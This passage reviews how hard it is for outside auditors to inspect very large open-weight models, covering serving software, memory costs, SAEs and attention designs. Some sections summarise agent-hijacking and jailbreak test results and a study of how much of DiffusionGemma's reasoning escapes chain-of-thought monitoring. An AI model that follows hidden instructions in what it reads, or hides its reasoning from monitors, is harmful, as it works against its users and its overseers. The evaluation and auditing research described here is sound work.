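The choice of serving program alone can change test results more than rounding noise does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same chip with five serving programs and a reference implementation, at temperature zero and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for personal computers. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Repeated runs with the same program usually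 gave identical scores, so most of this variation is systematic. Pape and colleagues trace part of it to default settings that users can correct.

Such differences reversed the ranking of two models only when their scores were already close. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B beat the DeepSeek model 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference program but lost 35.4% to 35.9% with another.

Hosts also differ in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied data from a service that lists 29 hosts and found that maximum prompt length, error handling and speed varied between hosts of the same model. They work for the company behind the service and did not compare the quality of the answers. A lower limit on prompt length could prevent an auditor from running a long-context test on one host that would run normally on another.

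### What evaluators record

Pape and colleagues examined 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which serving software they used, although at least 200 such programs and services exist.

Practice varies between two recent benchmarks. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a tool-use test, lists its software and chips but assumes that hardware affects only speed. Yuan and colleagues' results contradict this, but the effect on scores may be small here because the test has 1,000 tasks and limits each reply to 1,024 tokens. Rerunning one model with random sampling changed its main score only from 75.47% to 75.60%. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that temperature zero is not strictly deterministic. It runs its grammar test once at zero and three times at each model's default temperature, and reports the average and the worst of the three. It also marks the scores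 of reasoning models that don't accept a temperature of zero.

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model directly can record the precision of the weights and the KV cache, the serving program and its version, the chips, the batch size and the prompt template. An evaluator who uses a hosting provider usually has to rely on what the provider discloses about these settings.

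## Case reports: what it takes to inspect very large models

An evaluator running an open-weight model directly needs enough chips to hold the whole model. For the largest models, this takes far more hardware than holding only the active parameters would.

### Cheap to run, expensive to hold

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* show where the rest are. Each of the 61 layers has 384 routed experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers. The routed experts therefore hold

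61 × 384 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 1.55 trillion

parameters, or about 97% of the model.

At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would take up 0.8 terabytes, though the block scales and the higher-precision parts bring the real figure closer to 0.9. Analysis software that can't handle 4-bit weights needs 3.2 terabytes to hold them at 16 bits. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill about a dozen of these chips in the 4-bit version and 40 in the 16-bit version.

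Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes relatively little computation. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 98 billion (leaving out the comparison of queries with keys). Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model, needs about 140 billion, even though it has only a twenty-third as many parameters.

An auditor can't save much memory by loading only the experts that a prompt uses. Each token uses six of a layer's 384 routed experts. If the choice were random, the chance that a text of n tokens never uses a given expert would be (1 − 6/384)ⁿ, which is below 1% by 300 tokens. Real routing is less even, but a page of text probably still uses most of the model.

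### Why serving software hides intermediate values

Even with enough memory, standard inspection tools often fail on fast serving software. To read and write less data in the chip's main memory, engineers write fused kernels, which carry out several steps in a row and keep the intermediate results in a small, fast memory on the chip. Each step overwrites the previous results before inspection tools can read them. In ordinary attention, one head computes about 5 billion attention weights for a 100,000-token text, which take up 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, computes these weights piece by piece and never stores the full set.

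Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, checked which internal values a recording tool could access in Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model. Recording at most points, including the residual stream, left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. But the tool could not access the attention weights unless the kernel was rewritten. Recording queries and keys in 16-bit arithmetic also changed the output slightly, because it forced the software to break up a fused step. In an MoE model, such a change could also alter which experts run.

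MoE models have fused kernels of their own. DeepSeek's "mega-kernel" sends tokens to the experts, runs the experts and collects their outputs in one operation. It is 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as separate kernels for general use. LMSYS (2026) lists it among the kernels SGLang uses for the V4 models, along with one for the parallel residual streams. Researchers who want each expert's separate output, as Zhuo and colleagues did when they divided features among experts, have to modify such a kernel or run the model more slowly without it.

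Compressed attention could make attention weights easier to record. In a CSA layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each token attends to at most 1,024 selected entries and 128 recent tokens, so a head computes at most 115 million weights for a 100,000-token text, 43 times fewer than with ordinary attention. A tool could store them all, but the kernel would still have to output them.

### Reading activations from models split across chips

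Operators of large models usually split each big matrix among several chips. Suppose two chips compute partial sums of 1.5 and −0.5 for the same number in a layer's output. The chips get the true value, 1.0, only after they exchange and add their partial sums. A tool that reads the first chip before the exchange records 1.5, and one that reads both chips afterward saves two copies of the same output.

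Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how its engineers handled this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an MoE model with a trillion parameters. They modified SGLang to record the residual stream at one layer, just after the chips had combined their shares. SGLang batches tokens from unrelated texts together and splits long texts into chunks, so the engineers had to track which text and position each vector came from. They ran the model only on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text.

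Goodfire used ten eight-chip servers, each handling 14,000 tokens per second, to collect activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, or about 480 chip-hours. The compressed activations filled 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought. The 480 chip-hours don't include the SAE training, but they are an eighth of what a set of cross-layer transcoders took for the far smaller Gemma-2-9B. Recording one layer of a trillion-parameter model is therefore affordable for a well-funded outside team with the right software.

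Academic groups have mostly worked on smaller dense models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, applied the logit lens and steering vectors to five dense models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, split across four 48-gigabyte chips. Earlier logit-lens software ran the model again for each layer. Their system records every layer in a single pass and converts the vectors into token predictions only after the model has finished its answer. For a 1,500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, this means storing

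1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes

for each type of activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new system processed 20 to 25 tokens per second, compared with 0.6 for the older approach.

The details of this study need checking before anyone relies on them. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the tables show 17 to 28, and one caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The method is straightforward, but the study didn't test it on an MoE model.

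Recording at more points inside a model adds more overhead. With seven recording points per layer in dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, the standard PyTorch tools added an average overhead of 47%, while Yu and colleagues' system, DMI-Lib, added 3.6%. DMI-Lib copies each value to a separate buffer and moves it off the chip while the model keeps running. When they recorded all 325 points in a smaller model, including attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, because the connection between the chip and the host computer couldn't transfer the data fast enough.

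Newer tools can inspect larger models. *vLLM-Lens*, released in April 2026, reads and edits activations in models spread over several servers and runs about 20% slower than vLLM alone. Its developers measured this slowdown on the same cluster where they optimised the tool, so it may be slower elsewhere. According to the *vLLM-lens* package page, the design that makes the tool fast also makes it less flexible, since users have to edit the source code to record anything outside the built-in points.

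*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, August 2026) describes a tool that can read 34 kinds of internal value, including parallel residual streams. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its throughput is more than 40 times that of the standard Hugging Face library. Lin checked its outputs against other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in several of those tools. Auditors should therefore compare at least two implementations before they trust a surprising result.

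### SAEs that outsiders can download

In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released the largest collection of ready-made SAEs for the Qwen models, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers every layer of seven models:

| Models | Type | Width of residual stream | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 2,048 | 32K |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 5,120 | 80K |
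| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 2,048 | 32K and 128K |

The release contains 544 SAEs, with two versions for each layer. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a single feature removed the Chinese text. The team also used features to classify toxic text in several languages, to find gaps in safety training data and, during training, to reduce unwanted language switching and endless repetition. These uses give a developer of efficient models a reason to keep producing SAEs.

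The collection has two limitations for audits. First, all the SAEs describe the residual stream, so unlike dictionaries indexed by expert, they can't show which expert contributed a feature. Second, except for Qwen3.5-27B, the team trained them on base models, which haven't been post-trained, so an auditor has to check that they still fit before using them on a chat model.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed in June with a second collection. It also comes from Alibaba, together with the Beijing Institute of Technology, so it is not independent of the developer. It uses instruction-tuned models and also covers the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. But it includes no MoE models, and for Qwen3-8B, its largest model, it covers only the residual stream in the first nine of 36 layers. He and colleagues trained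 it on 14 chips and call SAE training highly resource-intensive. They promised to release the weights in the following months.

### The largest models inspected and the largest released

Public SAEs for larger models cover much less of each model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter MoE model. One was trained on general reasoning and the other on mathematics. Goodfire's model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, indicates that both are for layer 37. Because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can use these to study the features on an ordinary computer, but testing a new prompt still requires running R1.

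Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring model internals, lists SAEs for gpt-oss but hosts only the 20-billion-parameter version. It lists no GLM or Kimi models. The largest model it hosts is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the largest open-weight model, an MoE model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, Moonshot released it on July 27, 2026, with 4-bit weights and 896 routed experts per MoE layer. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes.

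| Model | Parameters | Published inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Public SAEs for all 40 layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | Interventions on the residual streams in every layer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Two public SAEs for one layer |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | One SAE, apparently not public |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No SAE known |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No SAE known |

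Kimi K3 is about four times as large as the largest model with a public SAE, and nearly three times as large as the largest with any reported SAE. The gap is wider for models with SAEs for every layer, because researchers have covered every layer of a 35-billion-parameter model but only one layer of R1. Laboratories may have inspected larger models without publishing the results.

The gap does not show that MoE models are harder to inspect than dense ones. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* introduced the SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest dense model with SAEs on Neuronpedia's list. R1 has nearly ten times as many total parameters as that model.

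### Which costs come from the design

Many of these difficulties would also arise with an equally capable dense model. It would probably need several chips too, and its operators would use fused attention kernels and large batches. MoE mainly increases the memory needed. To estimate by how much, suppose a dense model needed 300 billion parameters to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The true number is unknown, but it should lie between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and its 1.6 trillion total parameters.

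| | Dense model (assumed) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 300 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 0.15 terabytes | 0.8 terabytes |
| Operations for 3 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 0.3 × 10²¹ |

Under this assumption, the MoE model needs about five times the memory of the dense model but a sixth of the computation. For an auditor with a few thousand prompts, memory is the main expense, so the dense model would be the better choice. Computation is a larger expense for a team that collects activations for billions of tokens to train SAEs, so the MoE model could be cheaper.

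MoE can also make SAEs smaller. An SAE has about 2 × width × features parameters, and adding experts doesn't widen the residual stream. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters than the dense Qwen3.5-27B, but its residual stream is less than half as wide. Its largest SAEs therefore have about 540 million parameters, compared with 840 million for the dense model, even though they have 60% more features. However, an MoE model may need more features because it stores more knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million features each for Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 3.2 billion tokens per SAE. Each SAE has 4.3 billion parameters, more than the model uses per token.

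Parallel residual streams increase the storage needed to record activations, independently of expert routing. Recording one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 3 billion tokens at 16 bits would take 43 terabytes for a single stream and 172 terabytes for all four. Researchers can avoid most of this by recording only the combined vector that the layer reads.

New designs also require new software, but it can become available quickly. Interp-engine supported DeepSeek-V4-Flash by the end of August 2026, four months after the model's release. The work then starts again with the next design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* adds 196 billion parameters of "Engram" memory, which stores information about short sequences of tokens, to a 552-billion-parameter model. Tools written for V4 have no recording points for this memory.

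The memory requirement is a more lasting obstacle, and it mainly affects outsiders. A developer that serves a model to users already has it loaded on chips and can add a recording tool with a few percent of overhead. An outside auditor has to rent a dozen or more chips to read any activations, or rely on a host such as Neuronpedia and accept its choice of models and tools.

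## Records of released models: do labs with less compute choose designs that are harder to audit?

If the burden of inspecting very large models falls mostly on outsiders, it matters who builds such models and why. Labs short of chips may adopt efficient designs out of need, and those designs may make their models harder to audit. This suspicion combines three claims: that scarcity causes labs to adopt the designs, that compute-constrained labs use them more than other labs do, and that the resulting models are harder to audit. Any of these could be true without the others. If every lab uses MoE, for example, MoE may still make audits harder, but it would not make models from labs with few chips harder to audit than the rest.

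No published study appears to test all three claims together. The closest, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), simulates audits such as detecting lies in a language model's answers. It studies the trade-offs between access to hidden layers, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's probe, but does not vary the model's design. The remaining evidence is indirect and consists of developers' explanations of their choices, records of what they released, and tests by a government agency and by one developer.

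### What DeepSeek designed around

DeepSeek has explained its choices in unusual detail. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which its engineers published in May 2025, describes training the model on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 chip with reduced performance to comply with export rules. H800s in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H100s. The engineers write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited their cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although the network design allows 16,384.

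Slower links between chips shaped the design of DeepSeek-V3's router. The model spreads each layer's 256 routed experts over eight servers and sends each token to eight experts. Links inside a server carry about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while the network between servers carries about 40. A token crosses this network once for each server it visits, and the faster links then pass it to the right chips. To limit traffic between servers, the engineers let each token visit at most four. If the router picked experts at random, about 80% of tokens would need more than four servers, so the limit could easily change many selections. An expert can have one of the eight highest scores and still not run because its server is not among those selected for the token. This gives auditors another reason, besides load balancing, not to read meaning into every selection.

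MoE sends tokens to experts on other chips, which takes a lot of communication, so the H800's slow links don't explain why DeepSeek chose it in the first place. DeepSeek's engineers estimate that their network caps generation at 67 tokens per second for one user, while the much faster links in NVIDIA's GB200 systems would allow about 1,200. The export rules made MoE less attractive in this respect. The H800's only other reduction is in 64-bit arithmetic, which language models hardly use.

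The small number of chips is a better explanation. Training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. With the same chips and the same amount of text, a two-month training run for DeepSeek-V3 would take about 20 months for Llama 3.1 405B.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek later reorganised how it divides work among chips and dropped the limit on servers. That limit was the feature most clearly tied to the H800. DeepSeek kept MoE, which saves money on any chip, and made it sparser, reducing the share of parameters used per token from 5.5% to 3.1%.

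### Cheap serving as a rival explanation

The KV cache gives a longer record. The table combines DeepSeek's own figures with Raschka's estimates from *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue of model designs. For the V4 models, it includes only the part of the cache that grows with the text.

| Model | Released | KV cache per token at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 2023 | 389 KB |
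| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.9 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 6.9 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 3.2 KB |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores this part of its cache mostly in 4 bits, which reduces it to 890 bytes. Changes to the attention design account for a factor of about 120 in the 437-fold reduction since the first model, and using fewer bits accounts for the remaining factor of 3.6. At a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much computation per new token.

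DeepSeek's stated reasons for these savings would apply to any company that serves a model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites the demands of software agents, whose long sessions produce data that fills chip memory and disks and takes time to move between them. The paper's stated aim is to lower the cost of deployment.

Prices fit this explanation. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but only $0.0145 for cached input, about a fifth of OpenAI's $0.075. A small cache should lower the price of cached input, though prices also reflect business strategy.

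Companies with plenty of chips have also worked on these designs. Meta researchers introduced the parallel form of multi-token prediction. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that other labs are short of, developed the NVFP4 format and trained a model with it. Its Nemotron 3 models have some of the smallest KV caches in Raschka's catalogue.

Low precision doesn't always relieve a shortage of computing power either. For now, 4-bit weights mainly save memory. DeepSeek's engineers note that multiplying them by 8-bit activations is currently no faster at peak than multiplying 8-bit numbers, although future chips could make it a third more efficient.

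Every developer has a limited budget for chips, so the wish to save compute can explain all these designs even without export controls. Export controls may strengthen that wish, in which case labs subject to them should use efficient designs more than their rivals do.

### Which labs use which designs

The table compares seven Chinese models with seven American ones. Most of the figures come from Raschka's catalogue as of late November 2026. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for gpt-oss and Llama 4 when they released those models in 2025. The last column counts only layers that can read the whole text, because a layer with a sliding window keeps a fixed number of recent tokens. For models that mix the two kinds, the figure assumes all attention layers store the same amount per token. A dash means the catalogue gives no figure or doesn't mention the feature.

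| Model | Parameters active per token | Precision | MTP | Attention | Growing KV cache per token at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese developers** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.1% | 4-bit experts | Yes | Merged entries, partly with selection | 10 KB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.7% | 4-bit | – | Recurrent and latent, 3:1 | 28 KB |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 5.4% | 8-bit in service | Yes | Latent, with selection | 95 KB |
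| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | 4.8% | – | Yes | Recurrent and selective, 3:1 | 25 KB |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.3% | – | Yes | Full | 254 KB |
| MiniMax-M3 | 5.4% | – | – | Selective in 57 of 60 layers | 123 KB |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 4.1% | – | Separate drafter | Sliding window and full, 6:1 | 51 KB |
| **American developers** | | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 4.4% | 4-bit experts | – | Sliding window and full, 1:1 | – |
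| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 4.3% | 8-bit training | – | Local and full, 3:1 | – |
| Meta's 816B model (October 2026) | 5.1% | – | – | Sliding window and full, 3:1 | 66 KB |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% (dense) | – | – | Sliding window and full, 5:1 | under 145 KB |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 10% | – | Yes | Recurrent, with 8 full layers | 8 KB |
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM) | 100% (dense) | – | – | Full | 262 KB |
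| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 3.3% | – | – | Sliding window and full, 3:1 | 61 KB |

Both groups use MoE for their largest models. Among the catalogue's 2026 entries, the largest dense model has 33 billion parameters, and every larger model from any country uses MoE. The sparsest American model in the table uses about the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Precision is harder to compare because the catalogue rarely lists it, but developers in both countries have released models with 4-bit experts.

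Multi-token prediction (MTP) is more common in China. Raschka mentions an MTP module for models from at least six Chinese developers, but from only one American developer, NVIDIA. The difference may be temporary, since Chinese developers have begun to replace these modules with separate drafters. Tencent released a 770-billion-parameter model with a 10-billion-parameter MTP module in August 2026, and a version with a 3.3-billion-parameter drafter in November.

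The Chinese and American models differ more in the type of attention they use than in how much memory it saves. Both groups include models with very small and very large growing caches. But five of the seven Chinese models use learned selection, merging or recurrent layers, compared with one of the seven American models. Most of the American models use sliding windows, which are much easier to analyse because every attention weight still refers to one token and an auditor can rule out that a layer reads anything directly from outside its window. This difference between the groups is the best evidence in the record for the suspicion that labs with less compute choose designs that are harder to audit.

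In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted attention designs in 59 releases. They call a model hybrid if it mixes different kinds of attention or memory, including full attention with sliding windows. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. They also found five releases that reuse cache entries or token selections across layers, all from Chinese developers. According to Raschka, Google's smallest Gemma 4 models also share cache entries across layers.

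### Copying, budgets and missing labs

Many of the labs adopted a design that DeepSeek had already published. The difference in attention is therefore much weaker evidence that scarce compute systematically affects design choices than it would be if each lab had chosen independently. Raschka's catalogue lists DeepSeek's sparse attention in models from Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot AI. Baidu's model also uses the heavily compressed attention and parallel residual streams of DeepSeek-V4.

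Nationality is also a crude measure of access to chips. A lab can be short of compute because of export controls or its budget, and small Western labs differ in the designs they choose. The French developer Mistral adopted a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention for its trillion-parameter model in October 2026. Arcee, a small American company, built a very sparse MoE model but kept sliding windows and full attention. NVIDIA, the developer in the table least likely to run short of chips, made the model with the smallest cache.

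The most serious problem is that the labs with the most compute are largely missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their strongest models, so any table has to use the smaller models that OpenAI and Google release openly, while the Chinese entries include some developers' strongest models. The difference between the groups could disappear if the leading closed models also use merged or recurrent attention, or it could be larger than it looks if they use ordinary attention.

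Comparing only the strongest open models doesn't help, because at least ten of the eleven that Tan and colleagues selected in September 2026 come from Chinese developers, which leaves at most one model to compare them with. The eleven designs still vary widely, from full attention in every layer to mostly recurrent layers, although all of them keep some attention layers that retrieve entries from earlier text.

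### A lab that returned to full attention

At least one Chinese lab, MiniMax, has moved away from an efficient design. Its Text-01 model mixed linear and full attention, but its successor M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention in every layer, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, accepts that a lab with unlimited compute would have no practical reason to pursue efficient attention, but argues that developers find it hard to measure how much quality a model loses by using it.

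When MiniMax built Text-01, small hybrid models did as well as full-attention models on the usual benchmarks. At a larger scale, the hybrids were clearly worse at reasoning that connects several facts. MiniMax's engineers designed tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They didn't know whether those tests would predict performance at an even larger scale, or what other weaknesses remained.

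MiniMax also tried to add sliding windows to a model already trained with full attention. Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the full-attention model scored 90 and the sliding-window version 72 on finding the most common words in a 128,000-token text. Sun suggests that the heads that retrieve distant information form early in training and that later training hardly changes them.

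Sun adds that harder tasks need far more experimental compute before a difference between two designs becomes statistically clear. A shortage of chips can therefore make efficient attention more attractive to a lab while making it harder for the lab to find out what such attention has damaged. A lab that adopts it anyway may release a model with weaknesses that it lacked the compute to look for, which would be a problem for auditors even if the design were easy to inspect.

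MiniMax changed course again in June 2026 with M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. M3's successor, released in October, uses it in all 60. The company moved from a hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention within two years, a sequence that scarce compute alone doesn't predict.

### Open weights against opaque designs

An auditor's access to a model depends partly on whether the lab publishes it, and Chinese labs publish many models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of language-model research papers, found that 44% of the papers in 2026 that relied on a single model family used one with open weights. Chinese models made up 60.5% of that use, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half. Gemma appeared in 1.9% of these papers and gpt-oss in 0.7%. Many researchers use a model without auditing it, but wide use means more people know its quirks and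 write software for it.

Some Chinese developers also help auditors directly. Alibaba provides its Qwen-Scope dictionaries, and DeepSeek provides deterministic kernels. Their technical reports are detailed enough for outsiders to work out which of an inspection method's assumptions a design breaks. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model whose maker doesn't disclose how its attention works.

However, a developer can describe a model's architecture in detail without reporting safety results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Z.ai's own results beside CAISI's. Z.ai reported none for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards against misuse. An outsider had to produce that evidence, and could do so because the weights were open. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, choosing the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one. It then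 reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to rule out errors in the setup.

### Same attention, different robustness

CAISI's tests are the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American models on safety, but they measure how well models resist attacks and refuse misuse, not how hard they are to audit. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, did badly in two tests:

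- **Agent hijacking.** An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models.
- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, presented these results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", so it was not neutral. The gaps are large enough that this framing probably doesn't explain them, but we can't tell from the comparison whether they come from the models' design or their training. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the wider evaluation, is itself an MoE model with 4-bit experts, but NIST's summary doesn't give separate security results for it.

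CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered capabilities and cost and reported no hijacking or jailbreak results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the set that CAISI fixed in advance, which includes unpublished tasks, it was about eight months behind the frontier. It scored 46% on one unpublished test of abstract reasoning, compared with 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Benchmark selection is enough to explain the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates, and any developer can choose favourable benchmarks, whatever the model's architecture.

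The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 are more directly relevant to design. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is probably more robust to hijacking than the other open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

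GLM-5.2 has the same kind of sparse attention as DeepSeek-V3.2, and DeepSeek-V4 applies a version of it to merged entries. Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention without an indexer, yet it appeared less robust than GLM-5.2. Sparse attention therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a model resists these attacks. These are all large MoE models from Chinese labs, so differences in safety training are a more likely explanation. But the comparison is not controlled, because the models also differ in size and training data.

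GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were mixed. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop working exploits in ten agent tasks. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which uses recurrent layers instead of sparse attention, also helped with exploit development. Two models with quite different attention designs therefore both lacked effective safeguards against this use.

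CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' external safeguards switched on, including separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models without these safeguards, as someone running the weights at home would use them. The comparison realistically reflects what users can get, but part of the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the models.

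### DiffusionGemma, an unusual design that its developer examined

Google, one of the companies with the most computing power, has also released a design that could be harder to audit. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in repeated passes, usually 12 to 16. An ordinary model would need 256 passes to generate the same text. Each pass carries forward the current tokens, along with vectors, one per position, that people can't read directly.

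The vectors matter because many plans for monitoring AI systems rely on reading the chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines how much reasoning could escape such monitoring. The paper is a study by Google DeepMind of its own model.

The table gives upper bounds on opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of computing steps between two human-readable points.

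| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (dense) | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (MoE) | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is built on the Gemma 4 MoE model. Its depth is up to 28.6 times that model's if nobody can read the vectors, assuming the maximum of 48 passes, and 1.1 times if the vectors are readable. The MoE model's upper bound on depth is 54% higher than the larger dense model's, possibly because routing adds steps. The true difference could be smaller, since both depths are upper bounds.

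Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by limiting each one to information about a few likely tokens. Benchmark scores were essentially unchanged when they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. With the 3% limit, more than 85% of the kept tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, so most of what the model passes on is a draft of its answer.

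In another test, a separate model read the reasoning and answers of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 and tried to infer facts about their behaviour. It did about equally well with both, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma writes long answers as several blocks in order, which probably helped.

Some reasoning did disappear from the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It first wrote the 3, used it to compute the next numbers, and only then replaced it. An auditor would need access to the intermediate passes to see that step, because the finished answer doesn't show it.

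Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on details of this model, such as a step that pushes the vectors toward the representations of real tokens. Heavier training by reinforcement learning could also make the vectors less readable. Still, the study is a good example of how to examine an efficient design, because a fairly simple experiment showed that auditors can recover most of the transparency, although the equations alone had suggested a large loss.

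### How researchers could test the whole claim

Better-funded labs may differ from constrained ones more in how thoroughly they examine their models before release than in the designs they choose. Google published a transparency study of DiffusionGemma, while Z.ai reported no safeguard tests for GLM-5.2. Two examples can't establish a pattern, and Alibaba's SAEs for its own models are a counterexample.

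A direct test would need a measure of audit difficulty that works across designs. The three resources in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* would be a reasonable basis. Researchers could give auditors the same task, such as detecting lies, on pairs of models of similar size, ability and release date. They would record how many hidden layers, queries and probe parameters the auditors needed to reach the same accuracy, and how many chips were needed to hold each model. Comparing these requirements with each developer's access to compute would show whether labs with less compute produce models that are harder to audit. The comparison would also need the internal activations of leading closed models, which only their developers can provide.
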